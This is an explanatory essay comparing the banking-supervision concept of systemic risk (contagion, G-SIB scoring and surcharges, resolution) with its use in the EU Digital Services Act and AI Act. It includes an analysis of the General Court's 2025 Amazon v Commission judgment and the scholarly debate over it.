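# Banking-supervision origins of "systemic risk" in the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

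## What "systemic risk" means in banking law

In financial regulation, systemic risk is the risk of disruption to the financial system as a whole, with serious harm to the wider economy. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union built much of its new banking law around this idea, and it has since used the term in two laws on digital technology, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Some scholars think both laws apply the logic of bank supervision to a new industry, while others think the term means something different in these laws. In November 2025, the EU's General Court rejected one version of the comparison with banking in a case brought by Amazon.

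The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out what online services must do about illegal content and other harms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to the dangers it poses. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations).

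Much of the argument mixes three separate claims: that the term came from finance, that it means the same thing in the digital laws as in banking law, and that the EU built the supervision the same way, with an authority that singles out a few very large firms and watches them more closely than the rest. Evidence for one does not prove another. A legislature can borrow a word and change its meaning, and it can copy the structure of bank supervision for an industry in which nobody fears a chain of bankruptcies.

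The sources split along these lines. In *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, a report for a Brussels think tank with support or input from Amazon and Google among others, Broughton Micova and Calef (2023) write that the concept "seems to have been borrowed" from financial services. But they call the DSA's use of it "novel and very different", so they accept the claim of origin and mostly reject the claim of shared meaning. The German legal scholar Bovermann, in *Zwischen Missbrauchsaufsicht, systemischen Risiken und Innovation*, doubts even the borrowing, because he finds only vague references to societal risks in the legislative record to explain the choice of term. Neither side has much evidence about the origin. The meaning and structure are easier to check, but that requires a clear account of the banking concept.

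### The definitions

The EU's main statutory definition dates from 2010, when it created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in ..." that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy, the part that produces goods and services. The current wording, adopted in 2019, expressly covers harm to the economy of a single Member State. Both versions add that any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree, so a clearing house can qualify as well as a bank.

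Under this definition, something must go wrong inside the financial system, and the harm must be able to spread beyond it. A large loss at a bank does not meet both conditions if the bank's owners absorb it, and neither does a market crash that ruins speculators but leaves ordinary lending untouched. Bovermann finds nearly the same definition in the EU's main directive on bank capital and calls the second condition "transgressivity", meaning that damage to the financial system must carry over into another system, the real economy.

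Academic definitions have a different emphasis. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, quote one of the most cited, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott (2003), which contrasts breakdowns "in an entire system" with breakdowns in its individual parts. They attribute another to the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, in which systemic risk is the probability that an event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

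Kaufman and Scott describe how far the damage reaches and leave the cause open, whereas the chain-of-losses definition specifies a cause and so is narrower. If fifty banks failed at once because they held the same bad mortgages, the system would have broken down in Kaufman and Scott's sense, even though no loss had passed from one bank to another. Article 2(c) also leaves the cause open. The word "contagion" appears in the regulation's preamble but not in the definition, so a critic who treats contagion as essential to systemic risk is relying more on the scholars than on the regulation.

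### How a failure spreads

Financial economists usually picture the financial system as a network. In the literature that Broughton Micova and Calef reviewed, core institutions have more and heavier connections than peripheral ones. Some links are direct, such as a loan or derivative contract between two banks. Others are indirect. The most important indirect link is a common exposure, where two banks that have never dealt with each other own the same kind of asset.

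Systemic risk starts with a shock. The shock can come from outside the system, like a pandemic, or from inside, like the collapse of a property boom that the banks financed. It can hit one institution, as with a rogue trader, or many at once. Market structure and the condition of each institution then determine how far it spreads. The risk is historically well defined in finance, as Hacker and colleagues say, but the system is less clearly defined. Broughton Micova and Calef found "remarkably little evidence" that finance scholars had tried to define the system directly.

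Contagion is the spread of losses or failure from one institution to others through the links between them. In a hypothetical example, Bank A fails while it owes Bank B €80 million. B recovers 25% of this and loses the other €60 million. B's equity (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer any) is only €50 million, so B fails too. B owes Bank C €60 million, of which C recovers half. C survives the €30 million loss, but its equity drops from €40 million to €10 million.

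C now cuts its lending. Suppose it must keep equity of at least 8% of its loans. Its original €40 million of equity could support €500 million of loans, but the remaining €10 million can support only €125 million. Builders and shopkeepers with no ties to Bank A cannot renew their credit, and the harm has reached the real economy.

C had no dealings with A. A supervisor who examined C alone might have found a sound bank with a sound borrower, because B looked healthy until A failed. C could lose the same €30 million through a common exposure even if B owed it nothing. This would happen if C held €200 million of the same bonds that B's liquidators were selling in a hurry, and the sale pushed the price down by 15%.

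### What changed after 2008

Before the crisis, supervision was mainly microprudential, meaning it aimed at the soundness of each firm. The example shows why that is not enough, and a firm's prudence can also do harm. A bank that sells risky assets in a falling market protects itself, but when every bank does so, prices collapse for all of them. Macroprudential supervision aims at the stability of the whole financial system.

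In November 2008, the European Commission asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to recommend reforms. The group's report of February 2009 called for an EU body to oversee risk in the financial system as a whole. According to the preamble of the European Union's 2010 regulation, the group also held that macroprudential oversight is pointless unless it can influence how supervisors treat individual firms, and that those supervisors cannot safeguard financial stability if they ignore developments across the financial system.

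The ESRB was the result. The President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it, and the governors of the national central banks sit on its board. It collects data, ranks systemic risks, and issues warnings and recommendations to the EU, to governments or to supervisors. It cannot compel anyone to follow a recommendation, but recipients must either act on it or justify their inaction. Bovermann points out that because the risk lies in the links between institutions, no single bank has the information to judge it, so a public body has to look at the system as a whole.

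The crisis also exposed a second problem. A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to rescue it. Creditors who count on a rescue lend to the bank at low interest rates and with little scrutiny. Its managers can then take more risk, because the owners keep the gains while taxpayers bear part of the losses. Economists call this moral hazard. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international standards that central banks and supervisors agree among themselves, argues that this implied guarantee makes future distress more likely, and so imposes costs beyond the direct cost of any rescue.

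### How supervisors pick out a systemically important bank

Regulators responded to the "too big to fail" problem by identifying the firms in question and making them safer. A systemically important financial institution (SIFI) is a firm whose failure would endanger the financial system and which therefore faces stricter rules. The global banks among them are called global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Bovermann writes that macroprudential supervision deliberately does not start from individual institutions. This describes the ESRB well but the G-SIB regime much less well, because authorities there impose extra duties on named firms. Bovermann accepts that large banks rightly count as drivers of systemic risk, though a group of small ones can be just as dangerous.

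The Basel Committee compares a sample of banks, including the 75 largest in the world, on 13 indicators. The indicators fall into five categories, and each category has a weight of 20%. For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's figure by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000, which gives a score in basis points. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The table applies this method to an invented bank.

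| Category | What it captures | Invented bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms; securities issued | 200 |
| Substitutability | How hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments and custody | 100 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, trading securities and assets that are hard to value | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 150 |

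The bank's five scores add up to 1,000, so their average is 200. Any bank with an average of 130 or more is a G-SIB. In the current table in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, averages from 130 to 229 fall in the lowest of five "buckets", which has a capital surcharge of 1%. The bank must fund an extra 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets weighted by how risky they are) with the highest-quality equity. If those assets come to €1 trillion, the surcharge is €10 billion. If the bank's complexity score rose from 250 to 400, its average would reach 230 and its surcharge would rise to 1.5%. The surcharge in the top bucket is 3.5%.

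Total exposures across the sample were about €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so the invented bank's 300 points for size represent roughly €3.4 trillion.

Two features of the method matter for comparisons with other industries. The Committee measures the damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a cautious large bank scores as high as a reckless one that is otherwise similar. Size makes up only a fifth of the score. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found that the category affected banks that dominate payments and custody more than intended. Supervisors may also override the result, but only in exceptional cases and with documented reasons.

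The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, publishes the list every November. The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) counts 16 in the lowest bucket, seven in the second, five in the third, only JP Morgan Chase in the fourth and none in the fifth. Only two banks changed buckets. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that the surcharge for France's BNP Paribas will rise to 2% and that for Japan's MUFG will fall to 1%.

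The EU also uses a much lower and simpler threshold to decide who supervises a bank. Under a 2013 regulation, the ECB directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in total assets in the banking union, which consists of the euro area and any other EU countries that choose to join. National authorities supervise most smaller banks day to day, but the ECB supervises some of them directly, for instance those that are very large relative to their country's economy. Crossing the €30 billion threshold does not make a bank a G-SIB or subject it to a G-SIB surcharge.

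### The supervisor's tools

The Basel Committee aims to make the failure of a G-SIB less likely and less damaging. Capital surcharges mainly make failure less likely. If Bank B had started with €70 million of equity instead of €50 million, it would have absorbed its €60 million loss, and C would have lost nothing. Under the timetable in the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a higher requirement applies from the January fourteen months after the announcement, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028.

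Stress tests show whether banks have enough capital. Supervisors set out a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and the banks calculate how much capital they would have left at the end. The ECB takes the results into account when it tells each bank how much capital to hold above the legal minimum.

Recovery and resolution plans serve mainly the second aim. In a recovery plan, the bank sets out how it would save itself, for example by selling a subsidiary. In a resolution plan, a public authority sets out how it would wind the bank down or restructure it without a taxpayer rescue. G-SIBs must also hold a minimum amount of capital and debt that can absorb losses in a resolution, so that investors who knowingly took the risk pay for the failure. In the example, if an orderly resolution of Bank A had let B recover half of its €80 million, B would have lost only €40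 million and its equity would have covered the loss.

The Financial Stability Board also lists closer supervision of G-SIBs, with higher expectations for their risk management, risk data collection and internal controls. The ECB charges the banks under its system an annual fee to recover its supervisory costs. It sets each bank's fee according to the bank's importance and risk profile, and the large banks it supervises directly pay most of the total.

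## How the Digital Services Act took up the term

The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, after ten months of preparatory papers. Broughton Micova and Calef read a sample of those papers to see how "systemic risk" got into the law. In the first, a strategy document from February 2020, the Commission worried about political debate moving online and about threats to the "information space", but it did not use the term. In a later outline of the problem, it described certain platforms as "de facto 'public spaces'". "Systemic risk" appears only in the documents released with the proposal, which also mention platforms' "systemic role" in public debate and trade.

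Their view that the term came from finance is therefore an inference. Finance had long used the term, and the Commission seems to have chosen it deliberately, because four months later it called systems simply "high-risk" in its proposal for the AI Act. But "systemic risk" could also have grown out of "systemic role", without any influence from banking law. The sample also stops almost two years before the DSA became law and leaves out three European Parliament committee reports, even though the Commission's impact assessment summarises them at length.

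Microsoft, Booking.com, Tencent and the French and British media regulators also gave the project support or input. Microsoft and Booking.com, like Amazon and Google, run services with duties under the DSA. None of these organisations is responsible for the contents, and the findings do not obviously favour the platforms. For example, Broughton Micova and Calef warn that some platforms will probably save money by relying on the safety work of others.

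Bovermann, who doubts that banking law was the model, adds that Siegrist (2025), in *Systemische Risiken im Digital Services Act*, has doubts as well.

Article 41 of the DSA is better evidence of borrowing, though of a structure rather than the term. It requires each very large platform to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, has enough authority, stature and resources, and has access to the management body. The EU's 2013 directive on bank capital describes a bank's risk-management function in almost the same words, so the DSA's drafters probably consulted financial law when they wrote Article 41.

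### What counts as systemic

Article 34 requires platforms to assess four areas of risk. The first three are the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, and negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

Broughton Micova and Calef find two ideas behind the word "systemic" here. The first is reach, because a service that a large share of the population uses can harm many people at once. The second is that the harm can fall on systems a society needs in order to function, such as elections or public health.

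In banking law, a systemic risk must begin with something going wrong inside the financial system and then harm the wider world. Article 34 of the DSA keeps the harm to the wider world but does not require anything to go wrong at the platform. A recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees next) can work as its engineers intended, earn the company a profit and still steer teenagers towards posts about self-harm. Bovermann concludes that the DSA lacks the "transgressivity" of the banking concept, because any kind of effect on an outside system is enough. He reports that the legal scholar Katharina Kaesling reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 commentary.

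The Act also leaves open which outside systems count. *Sustainability and Risk Management under the Digital Services Act*, a peer-reviewed article, has to develop its own definition of the "system" before it can assess whether a risk missing from the Act's list, such as harm to sustainability, could also be systemic.

### The DSA beside bank supervision

The Commission designates the platforms and search engines that reach the DSA's user threshold, which equals about 10% of the EU population. Bovermann compares this test to a sledgehammer. Competition authorities first define a market and then ask whether a company dominates it, whereas the DSA relies on one number. The threshold counts "active recipients", but the word "active" excludes few users, since on his reading it covers people who only look at posts.

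Lawmakers knew the approach was new. According to the European Commission (2025), they asked for an early check on whether the threshold catches the services that give rise to systemic risks. The Commission found that the threshold does catch these services, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE.

The table sets the DSA's main tools beside their nearest counterparts in banking.

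| DSA tool | Nearest counterpart in banking | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Designation at 45 million users (Article 33) | The €30 billion threshold for direct ECB supervision | Close; the G-SIB score is far more detailed |
| Yearly risk assessment by the platform (Article 34) | Stress tests | Partial; bank supervisors set the scenario |
| Mitigation measures that the platform chooses (Article 35) | Capital requirements and rules on risk management | Weak; bank supervisors set a figure |
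| Temporary measures in a crisis such as a pandemic or terrorist attack (Article 36) | Resolution of a failing bank | Weak; the DSA crisis starts outside the platform |
| Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | Close supervision of risk controls | Partial; private auditors do the yearly check |
| Independent compliance function (Article 41) | A bank's risk-management function | Close |
| Yearly supervisory fee (Article 43) | The ECB's supervisory fee | Close |
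| None | Capital surcharge | No counterpart |
| None | Recovery and resolution plans | No counterpart |

The closest matches are administrative: a size threshold, compliance staff and a fee. They become weaker where the DSA deals with the risk itself.

The DSA has no capital surcharge, and for good reason. If a platform helps to spread a false rumour about a vaccine, the harm falls on people who go unvaccinated, and the platform records no loss for extra equity to absorb.

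### When the platform itself fails

The Act's lack of anything like a resolution plan is harder to explain. In October 2021, Facebook and the company's other services went offline for nearly six hours. Broughton Micova and Calef point out that millions of small businesses depend on social media to reach customers. Many candidates and parties also depend on it to reach voters, especially local and small ones that cannot get into the national media, and there is evidence that platforms help manage disasters. A longer or permanent failure could do serious damage in several of the areas Article 34 lists.

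Yet closure or loss of service is not among the factors platforms must consider under Article 34, and Broughton Micova and Calef found no discussion of it in the preparatory papers. A bank supervisor would want to know in advance who depends on the service and how quickly someone else could provide it. The Basel Committee's score for global banks has a category for this. On a narrow reading of Article 34, Facebook's six-hour outage would appear to have reduced risk, because the platform spread no illegal content while it was down.

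Bovermann reads the omission as a sign that the law is meant to limit the harm platforms do to others. On this reading, anyone who wants open digital markets might even welcome the collapse of a dominant platform. That is plausible in the long run, if rivals can take its place, but a shop whose only list of customers is its Facebook followers would still lose that list. Broughton Micova and Calef suggest that competition authorities and policy makers should consider the problem, which would leave it outside the platforms' own risk assessments.

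### What carries over from finance

Broughton Micova and Calef also tested how much of the financial concept could help platforms do their assessments. They had little earlier work to build on. A search for studies of platforms and digital services returned 900 items, of which they judged 38 relevant.

The network picture of banking also fits online platforms fairly well. Very large platforms are core players with many connections, and smaller services are at the periphery. A political party, a media company or an agency that manages video creators can also be a core player, whatever its size, if it is active on several platforms at once.

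Harm can also spread from small communities to large platforms. A 2017 study found that one community on Reddit and one on the forum 4chan accounted for 6% of the mainstream news shared on Twitter and 4.5% of the news from "alternative" sources (sites associated with disinformation or extremism). A threshold based on user numbers misses small sources like these, much as a list of the largest banks misses a group of small banks with the same bad loans.

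Platforms have common exposures too. Several use the same databases of digital fingerprints to recognise child sexual abuse material and terrorist videos. If such a database had a gap, the same video could get past the filters of every platform that relied on it, even if each had followed its own procedures.

The second useful idea is to classify shocks by whether they start inside or outside the network of platforms, and whether they hit one service or many. A terrorist attack that a user streams live on one platform starts inside and hits one service. A trader who sells fake Covid tests on several marketplaces also acts from inside but affects many. A cyberattack on one company comes from outside, as does a pandemic, which affects every service. The classification is meant to show who has to act. One platform can change its own rules on live video, but it cannot deal alone with a trader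 who sells on several marketplaces.

The domino model of financial contagion applies poorly to online platforms. In the example of Banks A, B and C, each loss weakens the next bank's balance sheet. Harmful posts do spread between platforms, but they do not bankrupt the platforms that receive them. Broughton Micova and Calef also find it hard to see how contagion could be measured for media freedom or elections.

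The idea of a shock also has limits when applied to the DSA. Finance scholars usually use the word for a single event, and treat market structure as making that event more or less severe. Under the DSA, the design of a service can itself be the source of the risk. The harm may also consist of millions of small incidents, none of which would count as a shock in finance. Broughton Micova and Calef compare this to pollution.

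### No agreed measure of failure

The biggest gap concerns what supervisors are trying to prevent. Banks have a measurable point of failure. One common measure of their distance from it is the z-score:

z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets, has equity worth 8% of its assets, and has a standard deviation of returns of 1.5 percentage points. Its z-score is (1 + 8) ÷ 1.5 = 6, so its return would have to fall by six standard deviations, from 1% to −8%, to wipe out its equity. A low score does not prove that a crisis is coming, but zero equity is an outcome that everyone defines the same way.

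For platforms, what counts as failure depends on the risk. Broughton Micova and Calef argue that any circulation of child sexual abuse material could count as failure. Failure is harder to define for elections, but international observers have criteria for judging them. Civic discourse has no agreed standard. Many studies treat polarisation as damage to democracy, yet it often results from struggles for justice, and the mainstream once considered abolitionists and suffragettes extremists.

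Article 35 calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but it is hard to say when a measure is effective enough without some idea of what counts as failure. Broughton Micova and Calef wanted the Commission, regulators, researchers and civil society to jointly set benchmarks for each area, so that platforms and the auditors they hire would not decide alone what is effective enough.

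### Platforms as judges of their own risk

For now, platforms make many of the decisions about systemic risk under the DSA, with each company assessing the risks of its own service. Finance, by contrast, has the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to judge the system as a whole. Bovermann thinks this difference alone rules out the banking concept as a model.

The contrast Bovermann draws is real but slightly overstated. Banks also assess their own risks, as he accepts. But in a stress test they all work from the supervisor's scenario so that the supervisor can compare the results, whereas platforms choose their own methods.

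Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the first two rounds of assessments by social media platforms and found little agreement among the platforms. Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google has no scale. The platforms also define severity differently. X considers how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether it can be undone, while Meta also considers which groups it affects.

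The results are therefore hard to compare. Most platforms rate each risk twice, before and after their safety measures. Facebook puts child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its measures and tier 2 after them. Instagram, which has the same owner, starts at tier 4 and also ends at tier 2. Pinterest gives illegal content as a whole a single rating, which is medium before its controls and low after them. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether Pinterest is safer than Facebook or rates itself more leniently.

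*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* objects instead that the DSA makes the political choice of what counts as a risk look like a technical one. Its main example is disinformation, which Articles 34 and 35 do not mention and the preamble mentions only as an illustration. Officials and experts now treat disinformation as one of the main systemic risks. Yet researchers still disagree about how common it is, how much it changes people's views and whether fact-checking helps. A government that blames public mistrust on disinformation can avoid asking whether the mistrust is deserved. The platforms also hold most of the data, which gives them an advantage in defining the problem.

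Comparing platforms with banks makes the objection clearer, though the objection does not depend on the comparison. Arguments among supervisors about how much capital a bank needs are also political, but supervisors can take for granted that a bank failure is bad.

### Can repeated assessment produce standards?

The usual reply is that vague terms become clearer with use. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* itself draws on research finding that, in other fields, the regulators, companies and experts who work with an open-ended rule gradually come to understand it in the same way, especially if they form a close community. Conferences and consultations on the DSA already bring such a community together. Siegrist, who compares the DSA with both environmental and financial law, likewise treats procedure as a rational way to deal with risks that nobody yet understands well.

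The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, could turn experience under the DSA into standards. Article 35 requires it to report every year, in cooperation with the Commission, on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The Board sees the reports of all designated services, so it comes closer than any single platform to the system-wide view of the ESRB.

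The Board published its first report in November 2025. Watolla calls it largely a compilation of what platforms and civil society groups had already written. It follows the four risk areas in the order of the law, does not show which risks are most common on which services or in which countries, and lists safety measures without judging whether they work. Watolla's complaint that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is weaker, because the sentence Watolla quotes in support seems to mean the opposite. In it, the Board writes that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised".

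The second report gives the reply only slightly more support. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on published assessments for 23 platforms and two search engines. It now sorts many safety measures by type of service, so readers can compare one marketplace with another. It also lists risks to minors among the most prominent. But it again declines to call any measure a "best" or even a "good" practice, and says that nothing in the report is compliance guidance. It hopes to identify best practices in later editions.

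Two reports are too few to show that the method cannot work. So far, though, platforms have got their clearest standards from negotiated codes and Commission guidelines, and much less from their yearly self-assessments. In February 2025 a code on disinformation that long predates the DSA became the law's first official code of conduct. In July 2025 the Commission adopted guidelines on protecting minors under a separate article of the DSA, and it now uses them as a benchmark when it enforces that article.

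## Amazon v Commission and the dispute over what it decided

In February 2023 Amazon published figures showing that its European store averaged more than 45 million monthly users, and in April the Commission designated it as a very large online platform. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), Amazon never disputed that it had passed the threshold. It argued instead that Article 33(1) of the DSA, which makes the threshold decisive, breached five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A German association of online retailers, bevh, supported Amazon, while the European Parliament, the Council and the European consumer organisation BEUC supported the Commission. The court dismissed the whole action on 19 November 2025.

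### The banking argument

Part of Amazon's case was a comparison with banks, which the court summarised in paragraph 69:

1. Financial institutions pose systemic risks because their businesses are interconnected and form a global financial system.
2. Marketplaces do not depend on each other, so they do not form a system. They do not form one with social networks or search engines either, because there is no risk of contagion between them.
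3. Marketplaces therefore cannot pose systemic risks.

The conclusion follows only if "systemic" has the same meaning in the DSA as in finance, where a company must belong to a system to pose a systemic risk. The court rejected this assumption in paragraph 70. It held that the DSA is meant to reduce risks "to society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Marketplaces can pose such risks even if they are independent of each other.

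This answer made it unnecessary to check Amazon's two premises, both of which are open to doubt. Broughton Micova and Calef give the example of a trader who sells fake Covid tests on several marketplaces at once, which suggests that marketplaces are not as separate as Amazon claimed. Amazon's first premise also simplifies banking law. The EU's statutory definition of systemic risk does not specify a cause, and interconnectedness makes up only a fifth of the Basel Committee's score for global banks. If the invented bank with an average of 200 had scored 0 for interconnectedness, its average would still have been 160, well above the 130 that makes a bank a G-SIB.

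The court took the purpose of the DSA from its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. In recital 75, the legislature justifies the extra duties by the platforms' reach, which gives them influence over public debate, trade and how people get information. Recital 76 adds that very large platforms may cause "societal risks, different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones, and that once a platform reaches a significant share of the population, its systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact. Neither passage mentions links between platforms.

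The recitals support the court on the main point, but the wording of recital 76 is a little awkward for it. If systemic risks have a disproportionate impact once a platform is large enough, smaller platforms presumably have systemic risks too. On that reading, size determines which platforms must address the risks, while something other than size makes the risks systemic.

### What a marketplace could do to society

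Amazon also argued that the advertisements and reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they hardly threaten elections or public health. The court cited Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, as support for the view that people could use a marketplace to spread such material.

Amazon's ban on political advertisements is weak evidence of a risk to elections, because it shows only that Amazon thought someone might try to place one. The evidence on consumer protection was much stronger. Amazon accepted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces, and did not dispute BEUC's point that illegal content was present on Amazon's store despite the company's efforts to remove it. Amazon said such products were more likely on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect. The court replied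 that a marketplace with more users gives more people access to a dangerous product, and that good checks in the past do not rule out harm in future.

Weak evidence on elections did not defeat the Commission's case, because the court asked only whether the legislature had made a "manifest error" in thinking that large marketplaces may pose these risks.

### The review of proportionality

The court accepted that the DSA's duties for very large platforms, from risk assessments to the supervisory fee, interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be expensive, force a company to reorganise and require complex technical work. Under the Charter, such an interference is lawful if it has a basis in legislation, leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a public interest and is proportionate. The parties mainly disputed whether it was proportionate.

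A measure is normally disproportionate if a milder one would work equally well. But the court held that the legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices that require complex assessments. In those cases, only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure is unlawful. Amazon therefore could not win just by showing that a milder measure was available. The court considered Amazon's alternatives anyway and found that none would achieve the law's aims as effectively.

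One alternative was to judge each platform individually instead of by its user count. Amazon cited the qualitative criteria in telecoms law and the presumption in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on competition in digital markets. It said few platforms are large enough to need such a judgement, so the extra work for the Commission would be small compared with the cost of designation to the companies.

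When it prepared the DSA, the Commission considered qualitative criteria but rejected them because deciding case by case would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not deny the added time and expense. That was enough for the court, which reasoned that the alternative would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needs for its other tasks under the law.

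This reasoning is about administration more than risk. The Basel Committee scores a larger group of banks on 13 indicators, so a more detailed test is workable in principle. But the Committee's indicators are amounts of money, and there are no comparable figures for a platform's effect on civic discourse.

The user count also misses platforms that are widely used in only one small country, a gap Amazon relied on in its argument. A platform that everyone in Denmark used would have about six million users and escape the extra duties, however much it influenced Danish elections. The court answered that such a platform is less likely to cause systemic risks at EU level, and that the EU has its own democratic process. Banking law, by contrast, covers risks to a single country, both in its definition of systemic risk and in its rules on which banks the ECB supervises.

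Amazon's argument about costs also failed. Neither Amazon nor bevh estimated the cost of changing Amazon's computer systems. Even a high estimate might not have helped, because under earlier case law consumer protection can justify substantial losses for some companies.

### Two readings of the judgment

Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, argues that the court settled whether "systemic" describes a risk's origin in a system of connected firms or how far its effects reach. On this reading, the court chose the second meaning, so links between platforms now matter only if they increase the scale or impact of a risk. Palumbo concludes that the court rejected the analogy with finance and gave the term "a more independent meaning", and welcomes this because platforms and banks pose such different risks.

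Palumbo's post criticised a working paper by the private-law scholar Catalin Gabriel Stanescu, who replied in May 2026. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, agrees that a risk can be systemic under the DSA without any interconnectedness. But he says that his paper never claimed otherwise, and that the court rejected only Amazon's version of the analogy. In his view the DSA still shares three features with EU financial law:

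- Authorities act before harm occurs.
- A few firms have extra duties because their size allows them to do great damage.
- Courts give the institutions broad discretion and intervene only in clear cases.

Palumbo and Stanescu disagree less than they seem to, because Palumbo writes mostly about what "systemic risk" means and Stanescu mostly about how the supervision works. The judgment clearly supports Palumbo on the meaning. But the court did not discuss where the term came from or whether the EU had copied the structure of bank supervision, so Stanescu is right that a broader rejection of the banking analogy goes beyond paragraph 70.

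Palumbo and Stanescu also disagree about whether Article 34's list of systemic risks is complete. If it is, platforms have no duty to assess a risk outside the list. Palumbo thinks the judgment suggests that it is complete, partly on the ground that the court did not use the word "include" when it went through the list. But the English text uses that word in paragraphs 66, 67 and 68. Stanescu's view that the court left the question open is more convincing.

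### Do the shared features point to banking?

The DSA does have Stanescu's three features, but they are also common elsewhere in EU law. Data protection law requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing before they start it. The EU's 2012 directive on major industrial accidents, known as Seveso III, combines the first two features. It places its strictest duties on sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances, which must write safety reports and emergency plans in advance. Like the DSA, it uses a numerical threshold to identify the operators that could do the most harm to outsiders.

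Light judicial review is even weaker evidence of a link to banking. Stanescu says that the EU courts' financial judgments follow the same pattern, but he names none of them in his post. When the General Court explained the legislature's discretion and the "manifestly inappropriate" test, it cited five earlier judgments, three about tobacco and two about claims made for food and drink.

The court applied a stricter test to another part of Amazon's case. Amazon argued that the duties to publish details of advertisements and give researchers access to data violated its right to keep business information confidential. The court asked whether the interference was limited to what was "strictly necessary" and whether a less harmful measure could have worked equally well, though Amazon still lost. If systemic risk were the reason for light review, the court should have applied the same test to both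 claims. The difference suggests that the strictness of review depends more on which right is at stake than on systemic risk.

The way the EU organised supervision is better evidence for Stanescu. Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, notes that direct supervision of risks at EU level previously existed only in areas such as competition law and financial supervision. Together with the DSA's compliance function and supervisory fee, this makes some borrowing from finance plausible. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* instead treats the DSA and the AI Act as a model distinct from the EU's other risk-based laws.

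"Macroprudential", Stanescu's word for the DSA's approach, also fits poorly because, as the court reads it, the DSA is not concerned with any system of firms. The approach Stanescu describes is closer to the extra rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs).

### Who should make the political choices

Stanescu argues that the DSA and financial law both grant broad discretion. Palumbo argues that this discretion is harder to justify under the DSA. The EU treaties reserve political choices for the legislature, which may delegate only more limited decisions. In *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment on powers given to private bodies, and later in *Short Selling*, a case about the EU's financial markets authority, the Court of Justice stressed that judges must be able to review delegated decisions against objective criteria. A choice is political if it requires balancing conflicting interests without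 such criteria.

Palumbo argues that the DSA delegates this kind of choice to platforms and to the Commission that supervises them. Suppose false but legal posts about a vaccine spread on a social network. The company could make them less visible, label them or leave them alone, and could defend any of these as a reasonable response to the risk. Its decision depends on its idea of healthy public debate, which the DSA does not define. Financial supervisors also exercise discretion, but they protect things that are easier to measure.

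Some of these decisions restrict freedom of expression, which strengthens the argument. In a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature had to be involved in making rules that allowed guards to seize ships and detain people, because the rules interfered so seriously with fundamental rights. Palumbo thinks the systematic removal of legal posts could also be serious enough to require the legislature's involvement.

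One objection is that the legislature did decide when it passed the DSA, listed the risks and required measures to be reasonable and proportionate. Palumbo replies that these terms are too flexible to guide the decision. Another objection is that Articles 34 and 35 may not require platforms to restrict legal posts, and Palumbo accepts that no EU court has ruled on this. The Court of Justice also has not applied its case law on political discretion to this kind of risk regulation, so the argument is untested.

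Even if Palumbo is right, the court was not necessarily wrong in Amazon's case, because it deferred to the legislature, where Palumbo wants political choices to be made. Palumbo's argument would matter more if a platform challenged a Commission decision that the platform had done too little about disinformation. The court did respond to bevh's complaint that the duties were vague, but only by saying that bevh had not shown that the vagueness prevented the duties from helping consumers.

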